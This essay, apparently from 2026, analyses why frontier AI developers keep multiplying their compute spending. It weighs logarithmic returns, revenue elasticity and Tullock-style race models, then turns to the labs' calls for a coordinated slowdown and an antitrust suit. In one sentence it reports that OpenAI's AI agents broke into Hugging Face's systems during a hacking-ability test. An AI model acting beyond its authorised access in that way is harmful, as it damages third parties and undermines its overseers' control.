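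The small developer's progress also depends on better algorithms working equally well at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by removing or replacing individual innovations in small models. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, the experiments and other published estimates together accounted for less than a 100-fold gain over that period, or at most about 1.5-fold a year. If the small developer's algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.8-fold, the gap after ten years is about 0.25 instead of 0.09.

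*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress in algorithms favored large scales, but suggests that researchers may have developed such algorithms because developers were scaling up. If so, a halt in spending could redirect research toward methods that work with less compute, and small developers might catch up faster than the historical record implies.

### A fixed share of an exploding budget

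A developer that follows the share rule will keep spending more on training as long as its budget grows. Based on figures in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), Anthropic's annual rate of spending on compute has grown about 92-fold since 2023. If it had always given half to training, its training spending would have grown by the same factor. Someone who saw only the training spending could easily mistake this growth for a willingness to spend without limit.

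The shares alone don't fully settle whether logarithmic returns limit spending. A developer that wanted as much training compute as possible over many years would also avoid spending 95% on training today, because revenue from serving customers would fund later and larger training runs.

Unspent money is more informative, though in Anthropic's case it is ambiguous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, so it clearly hadn't spent all its available money on compute. But it had committed to roughly $800 billion of future compute, about six times its cash, and may have been waiting for the data centers to be built. Logarithmic returns can explain why Anthropic divides its money as it does, but not why customers and investors have given it so much more.

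## The case that commercial value explains the growth

Customers may value equal gains in capability very differently. A coding model that fails near the end of most jobs saves an engineer little time, while a slightly better one may finish them without help. If small gains in capability open large markets, each doubling of compute can add about the same capability as the last but far more revenue. A developer would then multiply its spending for the same reason any company expands a profitable business.

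### From equal steps to a power of compute

Suppose that each doubling of compute, and so each equal step of capability, multiplies the value of the developer's models by the same factor *m*. Value then grows exponentially with capability and is a power of compute:

*V* = *A* × *C*^θ, where θ = log₂ *m*.

Here *A* stands for demand. It sets how much customers would pay for what a given amount of compute can do, and it rises when new customers arrive or existing ones find more uses. The exponent θ is the elasticity, the percentage by which value rises when spending rises by one percent. If a doubling of compute raises revenue by 60%, θ is log₂ 1.6, or 0.68.

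If a unit of compute costs *p* dollars, the developer's net benefit is *A* × *C*^θ − *pC*. One more unit adds θ*A* × *C*^(θ−1) dollars of value. When θ is below 1, each unit adds less than the one before, and the developer should stop where the next unit adds exactly *p*:

*C* = (θ*A*/*p*)^(1/(1−θ)).

This stopping point rises sharply as demand grows. With θ at 0.68, the exponent 1/(1−θ) is about 3.1, so doubling demand multiplies the best amount of compute by about 8.6. When value was logarithmic, doubling *K* only doubled the best budget.

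| Rise in revenue per doubling of compute | θ | Best compute after demand doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.26 | 2.6× |
| 41% | 0.50 | 4× |
| 60% | 0.68 | 8.6× |
| 80% | 0.85 | about 96× |
| 100% or more | 1 or more | no stopping point |

When θ is exactly 1, each unit of compute is worth as much as the one before. If the first unit pays for itself, so does every later one, and the developer stops only when its budget runs out. When θ is above 1, each unit is worth more than the one before. Such a developer would appear from outside to have an open-ended appetite, although it cared only about money. Altman's claim that value is "super-exponential" in intelligence implies that θ rises with compute and eventually passes 1.

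Cheaper compute now also raises spending. With θ at 0.68, halving the price of compute multiplies the best amount to buy by 8.6 and the best budget by 4.3, so the Jevons paradox that Axios invoked is a possible explanation after all. Better algorithms have the same effect because they make effective compute cheaper.

These effects could account for a lot of growth. At the rates given earlier for algorithms (3× a year) and chips (1.49×), the price of effective compute falls by a factor of about 4.5 each year. With θ at 0.68 and no growth in demand, the best training budget would rise about 23-fold a year. Actual training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, which an elasticity of 0.46, or 37% more revenue per doubling, would justify. But this calculation assumes the developer keeps the whole benefit of each improvement. In practice, its rivals buy the same chips and find similar methods, and their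 cheaper models reduce what customers will pay.

Spending past the stopping point also costs less than it did with logarithmic value. Suppose θ is 0.68 and the best budget is $10 billion, which brings in $14.7 billion. A developer that spends $20 billion instead brings in $23.6 billion, so its net benefit falls from $4.7 billion to $3.6 billion. That is a loss of $1.1 billion, compared with $3.1 billion for the same mistake in the logarithmic example. A company could therefore double its spending past the best budget and still make money on compute.

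### Markets that open at a threshold

AI revenue has sometimes jumped after a particular advance. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI took in about $28 million in 2022, including the first month of ChatGPT. ChatGPT and then GPT-4 raised its annualized revenue to $1 billion in 2023, and growth slowed to threefold in 2024. Coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, may have crossed a similar threshold around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026.

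Tom Cunningham, of the AI evaluation group METR, offers a reason to expect such jumps. In *Expenditure on Agents* (2026), he observes that AI agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all. A customer can solve many problems at little cost, but beyond those, spending more on the same agent achieves almost nothing. That customer would gain little from extra copies of the old model but could gain a lot from a better one.

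A blog post from the Dwarkesh Podcast estimates the value of an AI that could match a human software engineer while running on a single H100. At current wages, that chip should rent for more than $250,000 a year, about 15 times its market price. One objection is that ten million additional engineers would drive down what each one earns. According to the post, economists generally don't find that skilled immigration lowers wages in the long run, but an influx this large and fast might be different. A reader commented that AI may design a drug quickly, but the drug still has to go through trials in people. The $250,000 figure is therefore a better estimate of what the first such AI would earn than of what each of a million copies would.

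If markets open at thresholds, θ is high when the next doubling crosses a threshold and low otherwise, so the smooth power law is only an average over many doublings. You and Bye compare the industry's growth to a series of stacked S-shaped curves and leave open how many more will follow.

### Training once and running many copies

An AI developer trains a model once and can then run as many copies as its chips allow, whereas a company that hires a thousand engineers has to train each of them. Epoch AI argues that this gives AI increasing returns, meaning that doubling the compute more than doubles the output.

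The argument needs two assumptions. One is that output is proportional to inference compute *I*, since twice as many copies of a model do twice the work. The other is that a developer can trade training compute *T* for inference compute. It can train a small model for longer so that each answer takes less arithmetic, or it can train less and have the model produce many answers, keeping the best. If ten times the training compute reduces the inference needed for a job by a factor of 10^*c*, then

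output is proportional to *I* × *T*^*c*.

Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that *c* is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. Suppose *c* is 1 and a developer uses 10²⁶ operations for training and another 10²⁶ for inference. If it doubles its inference compute, it can run twice as many copies of the model and get twice the output. If it doubles its training compute instead, the better model gets twice as much done with the original inference compute. Doubling both doubles its total compute and quadruples its output.

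Output per chip can grow exponentially with capability even if capability grows only logarithmically with training compute. Each doubling of training compute may add only one equal step in capability, but if each step halves the inference that a job requires, it also doubles the output per chip.

More output may not bring in proportionally more revenue, because prices may fall. Epoch AI sets this effect aside in its basic argument. If output quadruples while revenue rises 60%, the unit price has fallen by 60%. For θ to stay at 1 or above, the price could fall by no more than half. A developer can therefore have strongly increasing returns in output and still reach a point where spending more isn't financially worthwhile.

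Epoch AI concludes that returns would increase for some number of doublings and then stop increasing. Training and inference compute can substitute for each other only within a limited range, typically a few orders of magnitude. Epoch AI shows that returns still increase if the developer keeps the ratio between the two within fixed bounds. But any product requires a minimum amount of arithmetic, because a model needs at least about one operation to produce a token, the small chunk of text in which models read and write.

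Because a developer can run many copies of a model, an improvement also becomes more valuable as the customer base grows. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, writes in *The Work Now Within Reach* (2026) that a single investment in model research improves all of OpenAI's products, which reach more than a billion people a week and 2.5 million businesses. In the formula, more customers mean a higher *A*. If θ is 0.68, a developer whose market doubles has reason to buy 8.6 times as much compute.

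### What the companies earn

Anthropic and OpenAI both grew quickly in the third quarter of 2026, but their finances were very different.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | 47% | almost 50% |
| Growth over a year | about 12-fold | almost threefold |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |

Anthropic's revenue had been only $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025. However, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) notes that growth had been 144% in the second quarter, three times the latest rate. Anthropic also went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. It attributed the loss mainly to expensive short-term compute, and also cited a charge of about $2 billion for matching its employees' donations. The adjusted margin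 excludes that charge and stock-based pay.

Slower revenue growth wouldn't necessarily make the spending irrational. A developer at its stopping point spends a constant share θ of the value it gets, so its spending should grow as fast as its revenue. Revenue that rises 47% every quarter grows about 4.7-fold in a year, still faster than the fourfold annual growth in Anthropic's compute spending that Josh You measured. In the third quarter alone, however, compute spending rose much faster than revenue, by about 77%, from $5.6 billion to $9.9 billion, partly because of the short-term compute.

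OpenAI's loss was much larger. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports that its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion, although the loss shrank relative to revenue. The two companies' revenues aren't directly comparable because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales.

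OpenAI explains its spending as a cycle. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Friar (2026) writes that compute leads to better models, better models attract more customers, and their payments fund "the next wave of compute". Friar supports this with the following figures.

| Year | Data center capacity | Annual rate of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | $2 billion |
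| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | $6 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 gigawatts | over $20 billion |

Both columns grew about tenfold in two years. Friar believes that more compute would have brought in customers even faster, and says OpenAI commits capital in stages as it sees evidence of demand. Another sign of unmet demand is Epoch AI's June 2026 report that demand for tokens seemed to be growing about tenfold a year, while the number that the world's chips could produce was growing three- to fourfold.

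But in the third quarter, OpenAI's revenue covered less than half of its adjusted costs of about $21 billion, and investors had to supply the rest. They may be right to do so if later revenue is large enough, but current sales alone can't justify the spending. Anthropic's revenue came much closer to covering its costs.

### A rough estimate of the elasticity

The simplest way to estimate θ is to compare the growth of revenue with the growth of compute. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose 4.8-fold and its revenue rose 12.3-fold from the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, according to Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's filing. If compute caused all of the revenue growth, θ would be ln 12.3/ln 4.8, or about 1.6. Friar's figures for OpenAI give about 1.0, and at these values neither company would have a point at which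 to stop increasing its compute spending.

These figures are probably too high, because demand was growing at the same time and the calculation attributes all of that growth to compute. If revenue also funds compute, as Friar says, the two would rise together even if additional compute did little for sales. The result also depends on the period. The same calculation gives only about 0.7 between Anthropic's second and third quarters of 2026.

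Cunningham derives a relation that doesn't require growth rates. Let *E* be a company's spending and *V* the value it gets. At the company's optimum, another dollar of spending adds a dollar of value, so d*V*/d*E* = 1. The elasticity of value with respect to spending, (d*V*/d*E*) × (*E*/*V*), therefore equals *E*/*V*.

Dividing Anthropic's third-quarter compute spending of $9.9 billion by its revenue of $17 billion gives an elasticity of 0.58. If this is right, doubling compute raises revenue by about 50%, and a doubling of demand multiplies the best amount of compute by about 5.3. There would be a point where Anthropic should stop buying compute, but growing demand would keep raising it. The average revenue of about $1.70 per dollar of compute is not in itself a reason to buy more, because at the optimum the last dollar spent brings in only one dollar.

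The estimate is rough, partly because much of the compute serves customers and doesn't make the models more capable. An estimate of the return on research and training should compare their cost with the revenue left after paying for inference. How Anthropic divided its compute spending in the third quarter isn't known. If research and training took 60% of it, the share Epoch AI estimated for 2025, they would have cost $5.9 billion against $13 billion of remaining revenue, an elasticity of 0.46. If the share had fallen to 30%, the elasticity would be 0.30, and doubling research and training compute would raise the remaining revenue by 23%.

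Under the generous assumptions above, 0.46 is also the elasticity needed to justify the growth in training costs. The match is encouraging, but the estimate depends on a share from the previous year.

Accounting for other costs raises the estimate. Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud companies as revenue, then pays those companies a share. If these payments and other costs that rise with sales took a fifth of revenue, the value of its compute would be a fifth lower and the overall elasticity would be 0.73 instead of 0.58.

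Cunningham's result also holds only if the company is at its optimum, and Anthropic may be far from it because it buys compute years before it knows how much it can sell. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses that the company's customers can leave at any time. Anthropic's future commitments had reached about $895 billion by November, most of it for compute and infrastructure. To keep compute near 58% of revenue, Anthropic would need about $1.5 trillion in sales over the life of these contracts, more than 20 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

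The same calculation doesn't work for other periods and companies. Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 was 1.5 times its revenue of $4.5 billion. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI, while its reported growth implies revenue of about $22 billion in the first three quarters. The calculation would give both companies an elasticity above 1, and at that elasticity there is no stopping point. They were therefore either spending too much or spending to earn revenue later.

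Spending for later revenue makes sense when a model takes months to develop and then sells for months more. But the estimated elasticity then depends heavily on which year's revenue one counts. Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, a fifth of the roughly $33 billion it took in during the first nine months of 2026. Its elasticity for 2025 is 1.5 using 2025 revenue and less than 0.2 using 2026 revenue. The low figure is no more reliable than the high one, since Anthropic also needed its 2026 compute to earn the 2026 revenue.

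### What else raises revenue

Revenue also depends on products, adoption and the cost of running models, so none of these estimates directly measures the value of doubling compute. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* credits both newer models and business products for the company's recent growth. Dina also cites price cuts and a bigger push into agents. A company might have earned much less from a new model if its product were bad, or more from the old model by improving the product.

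Adoption can continue for years even if the models don't improve. OpenAI found that people on individual ChatGPT plans sent about 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first month, and tried about twice as many kinds of task. You and Bye expect that if progress stopped, the industry's revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while as more people adopted existing models. Anthropic's large customers also greatly expanded their use. Caijing reports that the company's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that existing customers spent about nine times as much as they had a year earlier. Those customers may have been buying more because the models improved, or because they had learned how to use them.

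Cheaper inference lets a developer earn more from the same chips. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li reports that the world's AI chips could do 4.6 times as much agent work as a year earlier, although their raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work. Friar reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol helped improve the software that runs the company's models and reduced the cost of serving customers by 20%.

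These other causes wouldn't have to be very large to change the conclusion. Anthropic's revenue grew about 2.5 times as much as its compute spending over the year to the third quarter. If adoption, products and cheaper inference together multiplied revenue by more than that, the elasticity was below 1, and the company had a stopping point. Inference improvements as large as those Li found could account for much of this factor, unless competition forced the company to pass the savings on to customers. Anthropic did lose about $600 million of revenue to price cuts and discounts between the second and third quarters.

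Rising compute prices complicate the comparison further. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast post, short-term rental prices had risen at least 40% from their low in February 2026. The best amount of compute depends on *A*/*p*, so a developer would need 40% more demand just to keep buying the same amount. Developers bought more, which suggests they expected demand to grow even faster. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Patel (2026) expects those two companies to outbid other buyers because they can earn more from each chip.

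Adoption and capability are also hard to separate. You and Bye ask whether each new level of capability starts its own wave of adoption or whether AI as a whole is in a single wave that will end. If each level starts a new wave, then much of what looks like adoption is a delayed return on training compute, and estimates of that return based on current revenue are too low. If there is only one wave, developers could be mistaking growth in adoption for a return on scale, and they would find out only when that growth slowed.

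The revenue figures are therefore much better evidence for buying more compute than for training ever-larger models. Developers can justify new inference capacity directly by what customers pay to use it, but they have to infer the value of another doubling of training compute from revenue growth that also has several other causes.

Some of that growth also came from winning customers from rivals. You and Bye caution that Anthropic was starting from behind and overtaking OpenAI, so they add the two companies' revenues together. Combined annualized revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in roughly the first eight months of 2026. That is still very fast growth, but slower than Anthropic's own. When a customer switches from one developer to the other, the new developer's revenue rises but the combined total does not. A doubling of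 compute can therefore be worth more to the company that pays for it than to the industry as a whole.

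## The case that competition explains the growth

If much of the return on compute comes from winning customers away from rivals, developers may be spending mainly to keep their market share. Each would then prefer that they all spend less, but none could cut its own budget alone without losing customers.

### A contest for a prize

The economist Gordon Tullock devised a simple model of this situation. Several rivals spend money to win one prize, and the losers don't get their money back. Each rival's chance of winning is its own spending raised to a power *m*, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all rivals. If two AI labs spend *x*₁ and *x*₂, the first lab's chance is

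*x*₁^*m*/(*x*₁^*m* + *x*₂^*m*),

and its odds against the second are (*x*₁/*x*₂)^*m*. Only the ratio of their spending matters. The power *m* measures how strongly spending affects the outcome. When *m* is 1, a lab that spends twice as much as its rival has odds of 2 to 1. When *m* is 3, the same advantage gives odds of 8 to 1.

The contest model fits well with logarithmic returns. On a logarithmic curve, a lab with twice its rival's compute is the same step ahead in capability whether the two spend millions or billions. Each step multiplies the leader's odds of winning by 2^*m*, also at any scale. A lab may therefore keep paying for steps that its customers would barely notice, because it would be a step behind without them.

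Suppose the prize is worth *V* dollars. For a lab that spends *x* and has a chance *p* of winning, the next dollar adds *mVp*(1 − *p*)/*x* dollars of expected winnings. The lab should stop when this equals one dollar. With *n* equal rivals, each has a chance of 1/*n*, so each spends

*m* × *V* × (*n* − 1)/*n*².

If two labs compete for $1 trillion and *m* is 1, each spends $250 billion. Below that level, both have a reason to spend more. If only one lab doubles its spending, its chance of winning rises from 1/2 to 2/3, which is worth about $167 billion.

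| Both labs now spend | Net benefit of doubling alone | Net benefit if both double |
|---|---|---|
| $25 billion | +$142 billion | −$25 billion |
| $50 billion | +$117 billion | −$50 billion |
| $100 billion | +$67 billion | −$100 billion |
| $250 billion | −$83 billion | −$250 billion |

If both labs double their spending, each still has a 1/2 chance of winning, so neither gains anything from the extra money. Both would be better off agreeing to stay at $25 billion, but each would be tempted to break the agreement. The next table gives a lab's expected winnings minus its spending.

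| | Rival spends $25 billion | Rival spends $250 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Lab spends $25 billion | $475 billion | $66 billion |
| Lab spends $250 billion | $659 billion | $250 billion |

The lab does better by spending $250 billion, whatever the rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

A lab that would welcome a joint cut wouldn't necessarily follow a rival's cut. If one lab halves its spending from $250 billion to $125 billion, the other's best response is to spend $229 billion, only 9% less than before. The first lab's chance of winning falls to 35%. Keeping up with a rival isn't always the best response either. If one lab spends $500 billion, the other's best budget is $207 billion. Such competition explains high spending by rivals that are roughly level, but a lab that has fallen far behind has less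 reason to spend.

### Why a race doesn't explain growth by itself

The formula gives a fixed sum, so spending in the contest rises only if the prize, the number of rivals or the sensitivity *m* rises.

| | Spending per lab | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| Two labs, *m* = 1, $1 trillion prize | $250 billion | $500 billion |
| The prize doubles | $500 billion | $1 trillion |
| A third lab joins | $222 billion | $667 billion |
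| *m* rises to 1.5 | $375 billion | $750 billion |

More rivals raise total spending but lower the amount each one spends, so they can't explain why individual developers have multiplied their budgets. Sensitivity can't keep rising for long either. With two equal labs and *m* above 2, the formula makes each lab spend more than half the prize. Each can expect to win only half, so it would do better to drop out. Only a growing prize can sustain growth of three- or fourfold a year.

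The prize may well have grown that fast. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic has grown at least threefold a year since 2024. But that growth would have raised spending even without a race. A company that spends until another dollar would return less than a dollar spends a constant share of the value it gets, and a company in a contest spends a constant share of the prize, so growth rates can't show which explanation is right.

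The estimates of elasticity have the same weakness. In a contest between two equal labs, a lab that spends 1% more raises its expected winnings by *m*/2 percent. A contest with *m* at about 1.2 would therefore produce Anthropic's estimated elasticity of 0.58, even if extra compute only moved customers from one company to the other without enlarging the market.

We can't infer the size of the prize from spending either. OpenAI and Anthropic were each spending roughly $45 billion a year on compute in 2026. For two equal rivals, this implies that *m* × *V* is about $180 billion. If the prize is their combined annualized revenue of $105 billion, *m* is 1.7, which would mean a fierce contest for today's customers. If the prize is a future market ten times as large, *m* is only 0.17, which would mean a much looser contest.

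As with logarithmic returns, spending is unlikely to have been climbing slowly toward a fixed equilibrium. If Anthropic and an equal rival had been competing for $1 trillion in 2023, with *m* at 1, the last dollar of the $433 million Anthropic spent on compute that year would have returned more than $500. More likely, few investors believed in a prize that large then, and the expected prize grew as the technology started to sell.

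### How much spending decides the winner

The race explanation also works only if *m* is reasonably large. If a bigger budget barely improves a developer's position, the developer has little reason to increase its budget in response to a rival's.

Customers can move quickly when a product falls short. Axios reports that when Anthropic limited its customers' usage at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own limits. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), from the technology newsletter Second Thoughts, describes a shift in the second quarter of the year. Insiders had largely agreed that Anthropic was ahead in the areas that mattered most, but within a couple of months many were returning to OpenAI's tools for coding and research. Shortages of compute had contributed to outages and usage limits at Anthropic. A company that buys too little compute may therefore lose business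 it already had.

However, according to the same article, only five companies had been able to pay for leading models, and three of them, Google, Meta and xAI, had little success to show for it at that point. xAI was handing one of its giant data centers over to Anthropic. OpenAI's and Anthropic's results don't follow spending closely either. Anthropic spent 42% as much as OpenAI on compute in 2025. With *m* at 1, this would give Anthropic odds of 0.42 to 1, or about 30% of a market divided between the two. In the third quarter of 2026, it had 63% of their combined revenue, although the two companies count revenue differently. One outcome can't refute a model that predicts probabilities, but researchers, products and timing seem to have mattered at least as much as budget.

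*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) models developers as competing in several areas at once, such as mathematics, coding and science. Each invests to raise its expected win rate in comparisons with rivals' models. The study finds that the performance frontier has become increasingly crowded, although developers keep their own strengths and weaknesses. Crowding would be expected if developers were afraid to fall behind, but it could also arise because they learn the same methods and buy the same chips. The model is not evidence that developers care about relative performance, because it assumes that they do.

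Competition can also discourage spending. *Power Couple?* (2026), a study of AI and renewable energy, models two developers that choose how capable to make their models and then set prices. Competition in this model can make revenue rise more slowly as both developers become more capable, so a dominant developer has more reason to expand its compute than one with a close competitor. Tullock's contest leaves out this effect because its prize is fixed. If AI companies compete mainly by cutting prices, competition may shrink the prize by more than it increases the incentive to win it.

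### A model of the race under shared risk

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) contains the most detailed recent model. In it, three labs start with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and compete to develop AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to devote to making its models more capable. A lab that reaches the goal earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any lab's AI would destroy the prospects of all three.

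In Gan's main scenario, racing labs take 18 months to go from start to finish, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1% probability of catastrophe. These figures rest on illustrative assumptions, many from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and aren't estimates of the actual risk.

The labs go faster than the common rule because each wants to beat the others to the prize and each bears only part of the danger that its own speed creates. When Gan removes the contest but leaves the shared danger, over 90% of the gap in catastrophe probability disappears. That figure depends on which of the two is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

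Gan's model is better at showing how a race would work than at showing that one is under way. Gan chose the sensitivity of the contest so that racing labs would devote half their compute to capability research. At that share, one more month of delay would reduce accumulated risk by 8.3%, and a lab gives up that benefit to go faster. Impatience and the shared danger together justify giving up only 0.75% a month. Gan attributes the rest to the contest, but because the research share was fixed in advance, the contest had to account for whatever the other two causes didn't. A strong private desire for progress could also explain the difference.

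Gan's model also assumes that each lab's total compute doubles every six months whatever the lab decides, so the race affects only how the lab divides it. A lab that halves its research share from 50% to 25% arrives after 22.1 months instead of 18, because its growing stock of chips makes up for much of the lower share. The model can explain why labs put so much of their compute into research, but not why they keep buying more.

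Gan finds that if a single lab adopts the slower pace of the common rule, its rivals slow only part of the way. The same restraint has much more effect when it binds every lab. In the ideal case where all labs published their findings immediately, they would slow to the coordinated pace without a rule, because no lab could get ahead.

The predictions of other models depend more on the circumstances. Gan describes an analysis by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh of two firms that face a shared risk of disaster and choose how fast to advance. The firms can keep racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high enough. Slowing down is harder when they can hide their capabilities from each other.

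### What executives say about their rivals

In Patel's February 2025 interview *Satya Nadella*, Microsoft's chief executive said that if intelligence grows with the logarithm of compute, any company that can supply a great deal of compute "is a big winner". Logarithmic returns alone don't imply this, because having twice as much compute as a rival puts a company only one step ahead. Whether that makes it a big winner depends on how many customers the step attracts, which *m* measures.

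Nadella was talking about hyperscalers, companies such as Microsoft that run the largest cloud data centers. He didn't expect a single winner in AI models, because business customers insist on several suppliers and open-source models would limit what anyone could charge. He also said that supply and demand have to match at some point, and that he used revenue from inference to judge how much to invest. He predicted that "everybody's going to race" to build data centers, that they would build too many, and that Microsoft would benefit by partly staying out of the race and leasing the surplus cheaply in 2027 and 2028.

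Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting, partly because Google could use surplus data centers for its other businesses. That would be a good reason to build early even without rivals. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came closer to describing a race in a September 2025 podcast interview. He said it would be very unfortunate if Meta misspent a couple of hundred billion dollars, but worse to be out of position when superintelligence arrived.

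All these remarks come from people with an interest in how others see the spending. A chief executive who blames competitors doesn't have to show investors that each new data center will pay for itself, and someone who sells cloud capacity benefits when customers believe that compute decides who wins. By contrast, when Patel suggested that a competitor might buy a trillion dollars of compute, Amodei still refused to risk the company by matching it.

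### The calls to slow down together

Developers' response to a shared limit on compute would reveal more about why they spend than their statements about current budgets do. A company trying to keep up with its rivals would welcome a limit that they also had to obey, while a company that wanted compute for its own sake would have no reason to.

During 2026, several developers asked for limits of this kind. Quartz (2026) reports that in June Anthropic called for a mechanism for leading developers and governments to collectively slow or pause frontier AI. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Altman said afterward that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Later that month, more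 than 1,200 employees of AI labs, including Amodei, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which Fortune (2026) describes as a request for the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if necessary. The signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

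*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 12, 2026) proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access their employees have. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own but made the limits on speed depend on its competitors. Amodei wrote that a coordinated approach would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A company in a race would make the same choice, because giving evaluators access does little to reduce its lead, while slowing down could reduce it a great deal.

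Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed with Amodei the same day. But Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, notes that Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, sells most of their companies their chips, had dissented two days earlier. According to Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, Zuckerberg also wanted no part of a joint slowdown. Hoffman suggests that cutthroat competition seems "hard-coded" into technology executives. Such executives may see winning as a goal in itself and might reject a joint limit even if it saved their companies money.

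An agreement among competitors to slow down may also be illegal. Amodei wrote that the US government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to begin. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that OpenAI then said it had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

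On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products in violation of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement. The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses, and treats Amodei's essay as an offer that the other executives accepted. The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and Huamani reports that they do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

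The plaintiffs share the race explanation's central premise that competition makes these companies develop AI faster than they would if they could agree to slow down. But their complaint is an allegation, and public support for a slowdown doesn't prove that the companies agreed to one or reduced their spending. The case makes a real agreement riskier, because a developer that wanted to coordinate would have to weigh possible damages against the savings. It might therefore keep spending even if all its rivals also wanted to stop.

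Critics see less admirable reasons for the proposals. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed slowing down. A leader gains more than its pursuers from an agreement that preserves everyone's position. This is a good reason to doubt that the proposals were only about safety, but it doesn't weaken the case that competition explains the growth, because companies that want to protect their lead, or to save money by agreeing to compete less, are also responding to their rivals.

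Shared danger is a more serious alternative explanation. Even with no prize for being first, a developer might slow down only if others did too, because slowing down alone would remove just part of the risk. Gan's two causes both lead to this preference, so we can't tell from the developers' statements which is stronger. The statements are also weaker evidence because a joint slowdown seemed unlikely. President Trump had rejected the calls for regulation, so an executive could support a limit without much fear of having to obey it.

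Amodei wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for developers to learn much from the extra time. He changed his mind because of faster progress and the Hugging Face attack, after budgets had already been rising rapidly for years. His willingness to accept a joint limit in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of what drove the earlier spending.

### What Anthropic did alone

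Anthropic has since slowed down slightly without waiting for its competitors. Amodei announced in a November 30 essay that it had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He called this delay "very substantial", since the leading American developers are seldom more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams improving its models' capabilities to projects such as alignment, the effort to make AI behave as its developers intend (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

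The contest model gives a rough idea of the delay's cost. At fivefold growth a year, compute grows by about 20% in six weeks, or 0.27 of a doubling. If the delay put Anthropic that far behind an equal rival and *m* were 1, its chance of winning would fall from 50% to about 45%. With a $1 trillion prize, the expected loss would be $46 billion. A company that cared only about winning would not volunteer for the delay unless it expected a reputation for safety to attract customers or staff. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits have joined Anthropic because of its safety practices, and that he has seen other companies take an interest in a practice after losing candidates over it.

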